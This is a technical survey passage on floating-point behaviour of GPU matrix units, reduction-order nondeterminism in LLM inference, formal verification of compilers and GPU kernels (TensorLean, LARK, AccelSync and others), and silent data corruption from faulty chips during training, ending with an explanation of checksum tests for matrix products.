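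None of the earlier studies they compared, including the SMT model, had reported this. The solver only chooses between designs that people have written down, so it could not have found it. When Khattak and Mikaitis simulated three earlier descriptions of the V100, the results differed from the real chip's on 22.5% to 55.4% of random 16-bit inputs. Their refined models of 11 NVIDIA GPUs had no mismatches. Even so, they learned of one special rule for extremely small numbers only after a user of their software reported a discrepancy.

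*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) applied the same method to AMD's chips. The table shows the recovered rules for producing 32-bit results from inputs in fp16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits.

| Chip | Products added in one step | Binary places kept when lining up | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Cut off |
| NVIDIA A100 (Ampere) | 8 | 24 | Cut off |
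| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | Cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, in pairs | Rounds after each addition | To nearest |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | To nearest |

AMD changed its design twice in three generations, so its chips don't all perform the same arithmetic either. In simulated matrix products that built high precision out of 16-bit pieces, the B200 had larger errors than the AMD chips, and the gap grew with the length of the sums. Khattak and colleagues attribute this to the final rounding. Rounding to nearest errs in both directions, so many errors cancel, whereas truncation always errs towards zero.

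### How good are the recovered models?

NVIDIA's matrix units truncate towards zero at each step, but Valpey and colleagues show that the operation as a whole does not always round towards zero. For example, the exact value of 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ is slightly below 2, so rounding towards zero should give the next 32-bit number down, 2 − 2⁻²³. Volta and Turing return 2 because they truncate the small term to zero before subtracting. Badash and colleagues, like Fasi and colleagues in an earlier study of Volta, call this rounding towards zero. The studies' measurements are compatible, but a proof that assumed true rounding towards zero would be wrong for some subtractions.

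Other disagreements are factual. An earlier study reported that AMD's MI100 uses three extra bits when aligning terms, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly and rounds once. They also measured 32 binary places for one step in the MI300, whereas a 2025 paper by Xie and colleagues gives 31. The program published with that paper uses 32, so the error is probably in the text.

The evidence for all of these models comes from tests. Badash and colleagues reproduced 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix products bit for bit on an ordinary processor, which is strong evidence for typical inputs. They have not yet replayed a whole neural network, as an auditor would want to. The MI300 model passed a million random fp16 inputs, then failed on one of the next 1.25 million, and after another correction passed ten million.

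Khattak and colleagues calculate that if N random inputs produce no mismatch, then with confidence 1 − ε the chance of a mismatch on a new input from the same source is below about ln(1/ε)/N. For ten million inputs and ε of one in a million, this bound is 1.4 in a million. One product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices uses over four billion dot products of the length they tested, so a mismatch rate just under the bound would still produce thousands of mismatches.

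### Reduction order as a tree

A matrix unit adds at most a few dozen products in one step, so software decides how to combine the steps. For a long dot product, the kernel may add each step's result to a single running total, or it may cut the dot product into parts, give each part to a different group of circuits, and add the partial sums afterwards. The second method is called split-K, after the usual letter for the length of the dot product.

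*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction order as a dependence tree, in which the leaves are the numbers to be added and each branching point is one floating-point addition. For eight numbers, a chain makes seven additions one after another. A balanced tree also makes seven, but finishes in three rounds by adding neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains. The two sums of 1000, 0.4 and 0.4 above correspond to the two different trees for those numbers.

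Swapping the two inputs of an addition doesn't change the result, even with rounding. So two kernels return the same bits if they round in the same places and have the same tree for every output, apart from such swaps. Some settings that engineers adjust for speed change the tree, such as the number of threads that share a sum, while others don't, such as how early the kernel fetches its data.

NVIDIA does not publish the summation trees used by cuBLAS, its closed library of matrix kernels. Yang and colleagues recovered them using a large number L, its negative and a tiny number r. In a dot product with 576 terms, for example, they put r first and moved the pair L, −L through the remaining positions. While L is in the same part of the sum as r, r is lost to rounding and the result is zero. Once the pair reaches position 192, both numbers are in the next part and cancel there, so the result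 is r. After that, the result is zero only at position 383, where the pair straddles another boundary. The library must therefore have split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

Researchers used the results of many such experiments to build their own kernels, then compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix sizes in fp16, using ten sets of inputs for each size. On NVIDIA's GB300, the results matched in every bit for 110,753 sizes. The other 60, which the researchers excluded from their 100% success rate, exposed a bug in cuBLAS. For a dot product of 8,648 terms, the library works in blocks of 64, which gives 135 full blocks and 8 leftover terms. It divides the full blocks equally among nine groups of circuits but never adds the leftover terms, so if every input is 1, it returns 8,640 instead of 8,648.

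When every input is 1, the eight missing products make the sum 8 too low. The standard bound on the error of a 32-bit sum is about 4.5 here, so a test against that bound would catch the bug. If the inputs have mixed signs, the missing products could partly cancel, leaving an error too small for the test to catch. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never calls the faulty routine, so the bug probably affects few users. But it shows that code can match a trusted library bit for bit and still compute the wrong function, so correctness needs a separate proof.

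### Deciding equality without running the kernels

Compilers often generate hundreds of versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that determines which versions will return identical bits. It reads the kernel's assembly code and traces a single thread with a symbolic thread number, so one pass covers all the threads. For each output, it builds the dependence tree, puts interchangeable inputs into a standard order, and condenses the tree into a short signature. Two kernels count as equal if their signatures match.

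When the checker cannot interpret an instruction, it includes the instruction's text in the signature. As a result, it can miss matches between equal kernels, but it should not report false ones. On 51,152 compiled versions for the GB300, tests on the hardware confirmed every match it reported. It grouped fp16 matrix products exactly right, but it split 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups when only 266 were really different.

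The claim of soundness depends on several assumptions:

- The checker reads assembly code, which another NVIDIA program then translates into machine instructions. That program may reorder additions, and a driver update can change the translation.
- Yang and colleagues assume that a matrix instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once. Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements contradict this, because the units drop digits while lining up the terms.
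- About 2,500 lines of Python do the checking, and they belong to the trusted base.

The mistaken assumption about exact sums probably does little harm here, because two kernels that pass the same numbers to the same instruction in the same positions get the same bits, however the instruction computes them. The assumption would matter more in a proof about the size of the rounding error, or in a comparison between different instructions. Translation to machine code is the more serious gap, because NVIDIA does not document the machine code format.

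### Answers that depend on other users' requests

A language model should give the same answer to the same question every time if it always chooses the most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how the services that run these models often give different answers. It also finds that a typical run of a language model contains no additions whose order depends on which circuit finishes first. This counts against the common explanation that answers differ because thousands of parallel circuits finish in an unpredictable order.

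The same question can produce different results mainly because the number of other users varies. A server processes requests together in batches, and each request adds rows to the matrices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a kernel's reduction order depends on the size of the matrices. A kernel may split each dot product to keep the whole chip busy when there are few rows, but doesn't need to when there are many. The same numbers may therefore be added in a different order at quiet and busy times, which can change the last digit of the result. If two candidate words have almost the same score, that change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

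A kernel is batch invariant if a request's result does not depend on what else is in the batch. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, where changes in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Rounding differences also affect reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another scores them for training. If the two programs round differently, training no longer optimises exactly the objective its designers specified.

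The remedy is to use the same reduction order for all batch sizes, even though a different order would be faster for some of them. According to Yang and colleagues, matrix multiplication with the Thinking Machines kernels is about 20% slower than with cuBLAS. The slowdown for a whole task can be larger. A discussion on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports a test that took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 42 seconds with the deterministic ones.

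Better engineering can recover much of this lost speed. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler so that it always adds in a balanced tree, and 19 of 27 test kernels ran within 10% of their speed when the compiler could choose the order. Their copies of cuBLAS's matrix products ran at 56–93% of the library's speed on large products, but PyTorch's compiler reached only 61–88% with no restriction on order. This shows that a prescribed order need not be much slower than an unrestricted one. The copies are not batch invariant by themselves, because they change the order with the matrix size, as cuBLAS does. The Chinese company DeepSeek has made the whole training system for its V4 model batch invariant. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library, which it reports matches or beats ordinary split-K kernels in most cases.

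## Can the compilers and kernels that drive the chip be proved correct?

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces wrong word choices by some of its Claude models in late August 2025 to a compiler fault on Google's TPUs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it chooses among the most likely. Claude's probabilities were in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the TPU's vector circuits work in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that had to agree on the most likely word could run at different precisions.

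Suppose one step computes the highest word probability as 0.4005 in 32 bits, and the next step keeps only words with at least that probability. In bfloat16, the same word has a probability of about 0.4004, so the next step drops it. Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround.

In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely words. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

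Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, and initial releases to a small group missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use.

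A proof would have needed a specification for each part. The change of precision was expected behaviour, because a compiler setting that is on by default allows it. A compiler can therefore follow its own rules and still break a program that relies on two steps rounding the same way. Top-k is easier to specify. The approximation may get the least likely words wrong, but it must never drop the most likely one.

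### Three places to put the proof

Engineers can prove a compiler correct once, check each compilation separately, or ignore the compiler and prove one finished kernel.

CompCert, a C compiler for ordinary processors, is the standard example of proving a compiler correct once. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* also lists verified compilers that turn tensor programs into C, but these don't produce code for the accelerator. (A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of axes; a matrix, for example, has two.) For accelerators, the proofs so far cover only individual steps of a compiler.

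Amazon's Trainium chip has several engines that run in parallel, and the compiler has to make each engine wait for the data it needs. It does this with counters that go up whenever an instruction finishes. In code without loops, the compiler can work out in advance which count to wait for. In a loop it often cannot, so a simple compiler stops all the engines at the end of every iteration. *A Barrier-Free Synchronization Algorithm for Multi-Engine AI Accelerators* (Sung, Shyamsunder and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that instead calculates the count while the program runs.

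Suppose an inner loop runs three times in the first round of an outer loop and four times in the second. In the last iteration, an instruction needs the result that another engine produced two iterations earlier. That was the engine's fifth result (three from the first round and two from the second), so the instruction must wait until the engine's count reaches 5. If it waited only for 4, it could read old data without raising an error. Sung and colleagues proved in about 15,000 lines of Lean that their method lets each instruction start exactly when its data are ready, however many times the loops run. Kernels took 10–45% less time than with the simple method.

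The proof takes the list of dependencies as given, so if another part of the compiler omits a dependency, the proved step will omit the corresponding wait.

Translation validation checks each compilation. After every run, a separate tool tries to prove that the output matches the input. Nobody has to trust the compiler or even see its source code, but the tool has to succeed again for every new program. Proving a finished kernel correct is more general, because it works whether a compiler, a person or a language model wrote the kernel.

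### Rewriting a graph and dividing up the training

XLA's graph rewrites, such as the merging of operations in the JAX example, follow a large set of rules. Each rule has to hold for tensors with any number of axes of any length, which makes infinitely many cases. *TensorRight* (2025) shows how to calculate, for each rule, a number of axes beyond which no new kind of failure can appear. An SMT solver then checks the cases up to that number, for axes of any length. *TensorRight* proved 115 of the 175 rules it restated from XLA's algebraic simplifier, the part of the compiler that replaces expressions with ones that take less computation. The proofs cover only the restated rules, so they would not reveal a mistake in the C++ code that applies them.

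Training a large model requires another kind of rewriting, which divides the computation among thousands of chips. In the simplest case, two chips share the dot product a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Each computes one product, then they exchange and add the results. If the program omits the exchange or performs it twice, training continues with wrong numbers, and the only symptom may be that the model learns badly.

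*TrainVerify* (2025) uses translation validation to prove that a plan for dividing a model's training among machines computes the same function as the original single-machine description. To make this feasible, it shrinks the tensors, with a proof that the result still holds at full size, and splits the graph into stages that it can check in parallel. It verified training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion).

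Both systems calculate with exact real numbers. They would have accepted the precision mismatch in Claude's sampling code, because without rounding the two steps always agree. A proof about a plan also does not show that the kernels and the network between the chips carry it out correctly.

### From a tensor operation to accelerator commands

The compiler has to replace pieces of the graph with commands for the accelerator. On FlexASR, an open-source speech-recognition accelerator, a linear layer (a matrix product plus a constant vector) takes a few configuration commands and one that starts the computation. But the hardware behaviour these commands trigger, written out as a program, has 28 loops, nested up to seven deep, and the data are arranged differently in memory than in the original program.

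Bolt, the tool in the paper on compiler-to-accelerator mappings, proves that a tensor program and the accelerator it is mapped to compute the same result. The user first rewrites the tensor program until its loops match the hardware's, which took 29 steps for the linear layer. The user then states which tensor entry corresponds to which memory address at each point in the loops. Bolt joins the two programs into one that runs them side by side, cuts it at the loops, and uses an SMT solver to verify each loop-free piece. Without the user's statements about the loops, a leading automatic verifier did not finish the smallest example after running for a day, even with the loops already aligned. Bounded model checking also failed on even the smallest examples, because it had to copy out every iteration of the nested loops.

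Address calculations multiply unknown sizes together, which solvers handle badly, so Bolt fixes all the sizes before it starts. Three pooling operations and one form of convolution passed at the sizes of the real hardware, though the convolution took almost six hours. The linear layer and the other convolution passed only on scaled-down versions. The linear layer's proof took five hours with tensors half as long as the real ones, and the full-size attempt hit the six-hour limit. These two operations could still have bugs that appear only at full size, but the smaller versions have the same loops and data layouts, so they should reveal most configuration errors.

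Bolt also relies on the instruction-level model of the accelerator. Someone has to prove separately that the chip's RTL matches it.

### Missing waits

Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chip has separate vector, matrix and scalar units that share a memory buffer. One kernel for softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities, finds the largest score with the vector unit and then reads it with the scalar unit, but no instruction makes the scalar unit wait for the vector unit to finish. A simulator on an ordinary processor runs the two steps in order and always gets the right answer, but on the chip the scalar unit may read the buffer before the vector unit has written the result.

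*AccelSync* (An, Wang and Qian, 2026) looks for such gaps without running the kernel. The tool lists every read and write and draws an arrow from one event to another whenever the hardware guarantees their order. The guarantee may come from a single unit working through its own instructions, from a queue between two stages, or from an explicit wait. The tool reports a hazard if no chain of arrows leads from one unit's write to another unit's read of the same buffer.

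The tool found three hazards in 6,292 production kernels from Huawei's library in under 48 seconds. It also flagged 19.2% of 120 kernels written by language models, and caught all 688 synchronisation faults that An and colleagues planted.

AccelSync's method is sound and complete, but only for the ordering rules in the vendor's documentation. An and colleagues saw one type of hazard that the tool reports cause varying outputs on a real chip, but they could not reproduce the problem after a driver upgrade. The kernel still lacks the wait that the documentation requires, so it may fail again after another upgrade. AccelSync checks only the order of events, so a kernel that subtracts where it should add would pass.

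### Kernels that pass their tests

Language models now write many GPU kernels, and developers usually accept one if its output is close to a reference on a few random inputs of one size. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that had passed such a check in one public system, and 39.5% were broken regardless of the error tolerance chosen. Some returned a finite number where the right answer was infinity, gave different results from run to run, or failed when the matrix size changed. One system's kernels may not be typical, but stricter tests would clearly catch many faults that the usual check misses.

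Faults that depend on timing are harder. A GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads, grouped into blocks that share a small memory. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix kernel of about 300 lines. In a loop, its threads copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the slabs, and copy the next ones over them. The loop needs a barrier at the end, a line that makes all the threads wait for one another. Without it, a fast thread can overwrite a slab that a slower one is still reading, a fault called a data race. On a particular GPU the reading may always finish in time, so the kernel passes every test, but NVIDIA's documentation doesn't guarantee this order.

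### TensorLean

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, verifies finished kernels of the kind that companies use to run large models (Sutter, 2026, *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*). It leaves the source code unchanged and examines the compiler's output in PTX, the assembly-like language that most compilers for NVIDIA GPUs produce. For each kernel, it tries to prove that the kernel has no data races, finishes, produces output that is correct within a stated tolerance, and leaves the rest of memory unchanged.

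A developer writes the specification in Lean, in five parts. The first gives the mathematics in the terms of PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The others state what the kernel may change, how the tensors are laid out in memory, how large an error is acceptable, and what must be true of the inputs. Because the mathematics is separate from the memory layout, a reader can check the formula without following address calculations. The specifications total 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel source.

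The proof starts with a happens-before graph, which records the order that barriers and other synchronisation impose on reads and writes, much like AccelSync's arrows. TensorLean treats thread numbers and loop counters as unknowns, so one argument covers all blocks, threads and iterations. If every pair of conflicting accesses has a fixed order, timing cannot affect the final contents of memory, and TensorLean can then analyse the kernel as if it were a sequential program.

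Loops need an invariant, a statement that stays true after every iteration. FlashAttention, a widely used family of kernels for the attention step in language models, shows why this can be difficult. The specification asks for an average of the values v₁, v₂, …, in which vⱼ has weight exp(sⱼ) for some score sⱼ. Computed directly, exp(sⱼ) can overflow, so the kernel subtracts the largest score first. But it reads the scores in pieces and does not know the largest one until the end. It therefore keeps a running maximum m, a running total t of the weights, and a running weighted sum w. For each new score s with value v, it calculates

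m′ = max(m, s)

t′ = t·exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′)

w′ = w·exp(m − m′) + v·exp(s − m′).

The invariant is that m is the largest score so far, t is the sum of all exp(sⱼ − m), and w is the sum of all vⱼ·exp(sⱼ − m). It holds after the first score, when m = s₁, t = 1 and w = v₁. At each later step, multiplying by exp(m − m′) turns every exp(sⱼ − m) into exp(sⱼ − m′), and the last term adds the new score. At the end the kernel returns w/t, where the factor exp(−m) common to w and t cancels, leaving the specified average.

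TensorLean has general formulas for loops that accumulate a result in this way, and needs one SMT query per loop. The formulas are stated for semirings, which are number systems with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Taking the maximum can serve as the addition in a semiring, which is probably why the same approach covers both running maxima and running sums.

With rounding, the argument about m, t and w is no longer exactly true, so TensorLean divides the error in two:

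|output − specification| ≤ |output − exact value of the kernel's formula| + |exact value of the kernel's formula − specification|.

The tool proves a limit on the first term, the rounding error, and proves that the last term, the algebraic error, is zero. Requiring zero algebraic error prevents a wrong formula from passing because its error falls within the tolerance, as the eight missing terms in cuBLAS could have done. But any limit on the rounding error depends on a rule for how the matrix unit rounds, and manufacturers don't specify one.

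TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct. The 149 included every kernel of FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4 and of the matrix library DeepGEMM. Checking the other 66 revealed 38 bugs in six projects, 23 of them in FlashAttention. Half of the bugs were memory access errors, 13 were numerical, and two were miscompilations, which a proof about the source code alone would have missed.

One bug was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that never appeared in 17,760 test runs. Statistically, that many clean runs show only that the race occurs less than about once in 6,000 runs under the same conditions, but a large training run can call its attention kernel many millions of times.

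### What other kernel verifiers cover

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, by Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, presents Volta (unrelated to NVIDIA's GPU generation of the same name), a tool that checks an optimised kernel for equivalence with a simpler reference. According to Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Volta is complete for a well-defined class of kernels whose branches and memory accesses are known before they run. It also omits parts of PTX's memory model, the rules for which values a thread may read while others are writing.

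Koska and colleagues chose generality over automation. In their Lean model, every read from memory may at first return any value, and the memory model's rules then exclude the values that cannot occur. If one thread writes 1 to a cell, both threads pass a barrier, and the other thread reads the cell, the rules exclude every value except 1.

This also works when a kernel's path depends on what it reads. In one example, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter and get its old value back. The thread that gets 0 does the first job and the one that gets 1 does the second. Nobody can predict which thread will get 0, but the increments happen one at a time, so the threads cannot get the same number. The proof shows that each job is done exactly once in every run that finishes. It does not show that every run finishes, whereas TensorLean and LARK do prove termination.

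LARK takes less work to use because it does not consider every possible timing. It first proves that no two threads conflict between one barrier and the next, and can then treat the threads as if they ran one after another. Language-model agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. LARK verified nine of ten production kernels picked at random from popular serving software, and found a new data race in the tenth. But its model gives the kernel unlimited memory, so it cannot detect a write beyond the end of an array.

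*Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) describes an early preview of a tool that covers this gap. It proves that kernels written in Rust never read or write outside their arrays, have no data races and never leave some threads waiting at a barrier that others have skipped. Like AccelSync, it does not check that the kernels' results are correct.

LARK and the PTX model both treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers and leave rounding to tests. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead work with 32-bit floating-point numbers but treat functions such as exp as unknown symbols. A proof therefore holds however the hardware computes exp, but it cannot use any law about exp, such as exp(a)·exp(b) = exp(a + b), which the FlashAttention argument above depends on. ProofWright, an earlier system, proves memory safety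 for a wider range of kernels but, according to Koska and colleagues, proves results correct only for a class of kernels that handle each tensor entry separately.

Matrix units raise the cost of a proof most. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, a kernel starts a matrix product and carries on with other work until it needs the result. Volta covers only matrix instructions that finish before the next one starts. In the model by Koska and colleagues, the result can be anything until the kernel has waited in the way the manual requires, so a proof fails if the kernel uses it too soon. The sizes of their proofs show how much this adds:

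| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift a vector | 18 | 1,077 |
| Matrix product without the matrix unit | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix product on Ampere's matrix unit | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix product on Hopper's matrix unit | 98 | 16,973 |
| FlashAttention without the matrix unit | 67 | 2,045 |
| Layer that sends each input to one of two experts | 120 | 5,722 |
| Two threads sharing a counter | 15 | 876 |

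Koska and colleagues wrote these kernels by hand to keep them simple, and compiled code would be harder to verify. TensorLean's results on FlashAttention are more impressive in this respect because TensorLean starts from the PTX that the compiler produces.

### Below the last proof

Kernel proofs cover only part of the system that produces an answer. Another of the three faults in Anthropic's postmortem sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which could have happened even if every kernel on those servers was correct. In the worst hour, this fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

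The proofs also rely on the software that checks them. In 2026, AI agents helped find bugs in Lean's proof checker that could have let it accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, which Lean calls "kernels" (unrelated to GPU kernels). One has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in that proof is consistent. A Rust version guards against bugs in the compiler that built the verified one. One command runs all the checkers, so a bug in a proof checker is now among the smaller risks. TensorLean also uses two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5, which have much more code than a proof checker.

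The model of PTX is harder to check because people wrote it from NVIDIA's manuals. Where the manuals are ambiguous, Koska and colleagues allow behaviours the chip may not have, so a wrong guess is more likely to stop them from proving something true than to let them prove something false. Zhang and colleagues compare their model of each operation with measurements on real GPUs, which is good evidence but not proof that the model is correct.

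Before the chip runs a PTX program, NVIDIA's program ptxas translates it into machine code and may reorder its instructions. Suppose thread A reads x, performs an illegal operation if x is 1, and then writes 1 to y. Thread B copies y to x. Both x and y start at 0. In the order written, A always reads x before y changes, so the illegal operation never happens. But if ptxas moves A's write to y ahead of its read of x, B can copy the 1 into x before A reads x, and A then performs the illegal operation. Once a program reaches an illegal operation, PTX no longer guarantees anything about the result. Koska and colleagues assume that their kernels never reach one, but say they cannot yet prove this, partly because nobody outside NVIDIA knows exactly which reorderings ptxas may make.

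Proofs about the machine code itself would remove ptxas from the trusted base. Because the machine language is partly undocumented, outsiders would first have to work out its rules by experiment, as they did for the matrix units. The proofs would still assume that every chip executes its instructions as designed, which is not true of some chips.

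## How are wrong results from faulty silicon caught while the system runs?

A GPU training a language model in one of ByteDance's clusters kept getting parts of a matrix product wrong. The errors appeared at regular intervals in the 768 × 2,048 result, mostly as four wrong entries in a row. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced them to the matrix unit in one of the chip's execution units, number 94. The ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same execution unit gave the right answer for the same inputs.

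### Why nothing raises an alarm

A small defect can hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, or slow a signal so that it sometimes arrives after the clock tick. The circuit still produces a number, and most arithmetic circuits have nothing to check it against, so the program continues even when the number is wrong, which is called silent data corruption.

Memory has better protection because error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each number, which usually let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. But if a multiplier returns a wrong product, the memory calculates the extra bits from that wrong product, so it detects no error. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and found no connection between their memory-error counts and their wrong results. Their temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal. Memory protection can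 also fail. Lei and colleagues found a stored number with a single flipped bit that the memory should have repaired.

Manufacturers test every chip, but testing one for more than several minutes is usually too expensive, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). The test patterns target simplified faults, such as a wire stuck at 0. Real defects may cause errors only at certain voltages and temperatures, or only with certain data. One of the 23 ByteDance GPUs got 32-bit matrix products wrong only when the inputs were in particular ranges.

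Other chips pass testing because they are not faulty yet. Google sent some of its defective chips back to the vendors, and 29% failed tests they had previously passed. The vendors could not reproduce the fault in another 36%. Google picked chips that looked instructive, so these percentages may not apply to defective chips in general.

The studies differ on the cause of late failures. Mitra and colleagues, at Google, say that these failures usually come too early to be ordinary wear. Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of the faults in their study appeared around a year after deployment, and they blame ageing under heavy use. Either way, a single test before deployment is not enough.

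### How often chips compute wrongly

Google estimates that factory tests miss manufacturing defects in about 5,000 of every million chips, while the industry expects 100 to 500. The estimate comes from counting the chips that vendors had to replace, excluding those with other problems such as design bugs.

Google then ran longer tests on some of the replaced chips and concluded that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. These are lower bounds, because further testing kept finding more faulty chips.

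Google measured how often defective accelerators produce wrong outputs by inserting checks into thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days. The figure was 820,000 for ordinary processors running test programs.

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with Google's defect rate would have about ten bad chips and produce a wrong result every four or five days. This is a rough estimate because it assumes every bad chip produces errors at the median rate, but reports from large training runs give similar figures. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites six interruptions in 54 days at Meta and an estimate of one event every week or two at Google. Lei and colleagues confirmed 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every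 eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

### What the wrong numbers look like

Real faults are too rare and irregular for most experiments, so researchers introduce faults deliberately and observe the effects, a method called fault injection. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated the individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU cut down to two of its processing blocks. In each run they held one wire at 0 or 1 while the simulated chip executed one of 63 small programs. The work took over three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Another 28,000 cases ended in a hang or an error report.

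The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

Many training programs check only for infinities and "not a number", so they would miss about 99% of these values. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single bit, although many fault-injection studies flip just one. The low-order bits were wrong more often than the exponent, so many of the errors were small. Wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals, as they did on the ByteDance GPU.

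The shares are calculated over all wrong values, so faults that corrupt many values at once have the most weight. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of a block's output. The large share of zeros also depends on the set-up, because the output memory initially held zeros. In a real program, if the chip never wrote a result, old data would remain in its place, which may be harder to spot.

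### What they do to training

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. In each step, a forward pass computes the model's predictions and a loss that measures how wrong those predictions are. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Engineers follow the loss curve to see whether training is going well.

Tyagi and colleagues collected over 6,000 error patterns from a simulated NVIDIA H100 and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. In each run, one of 16 GPUs had a permanent fault that affected between 0.1% and 100% of the steps. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format and model, ended with normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The rest crashed or ended with worse perplexity.

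At low fault rates, the loss usually spiked and recovered, but at higher rates it spiked so often that training never recovered. In some runs the loss settled too high without becoming "not a number" (NaN), so the usual check for NaN did not trigger. In others the loss curve looked normal throughout while the parameters moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run.

Parameter drift alone is weak evidence of damage, because harmless rounding differences also make two training runs diverge. But the larger model also did worse on two language tests after such a run, which suggests real damage, although a model with 355 million parameters is weak at these tests anyway. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used real faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. According to Zheng and colleagues, Ma's group also saw parameters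 drift badly while the loss curve looked normal. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, finds that the effect depends strongly on how stable the training is.

A large spike is not a reliable sign of lasting harm either. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in different parts of two small language models. Attention, the step that determines which earlier words matter, scores each word by comparing two lists of numbers called queries and keys. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest change by the end. Errors in most other places caused bigger spikes that faded.

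The location of the fault matters in the backward pass too. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final parameter gradients did little harm, partly because training averages these gradients over all the GPUs. But a large enough error spoils the average. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe how one infinite gradient wastes every GPU's work in that step, because a common safeguard divides all the gradients by their overall size and so turns them all to zero.

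### The checksum test

Matrix products have a cheap check, which Huang and Abraham described in 1984. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], with the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The row sums of C can be calculated without C. Adding up the rows of B gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by this column gives

1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93.

These match 19 + 22 and 43 + 50. Likewise, the column sums of A are (4, 6). Multiplying them by B gives 4·5 + 6·7 = 62 and 4·6 + 6·8 = 72, which match the column sums of C.

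Suppose a fault turns 19 into 27. The first row then adds up to 49 instead of 41, and the first column to 70 instead of 62. Both sums are 8 too high, so the error is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 19.

If two entries are wrong, the test may detect the errors without being able to correct them. If 19 and 50 both come out 8 too high, both row sums and both column sums are off by 8. The sums would be off by the same amounts if 22 and 43 were each 8 too high instead, so they can't be used to tell which pair to correct.

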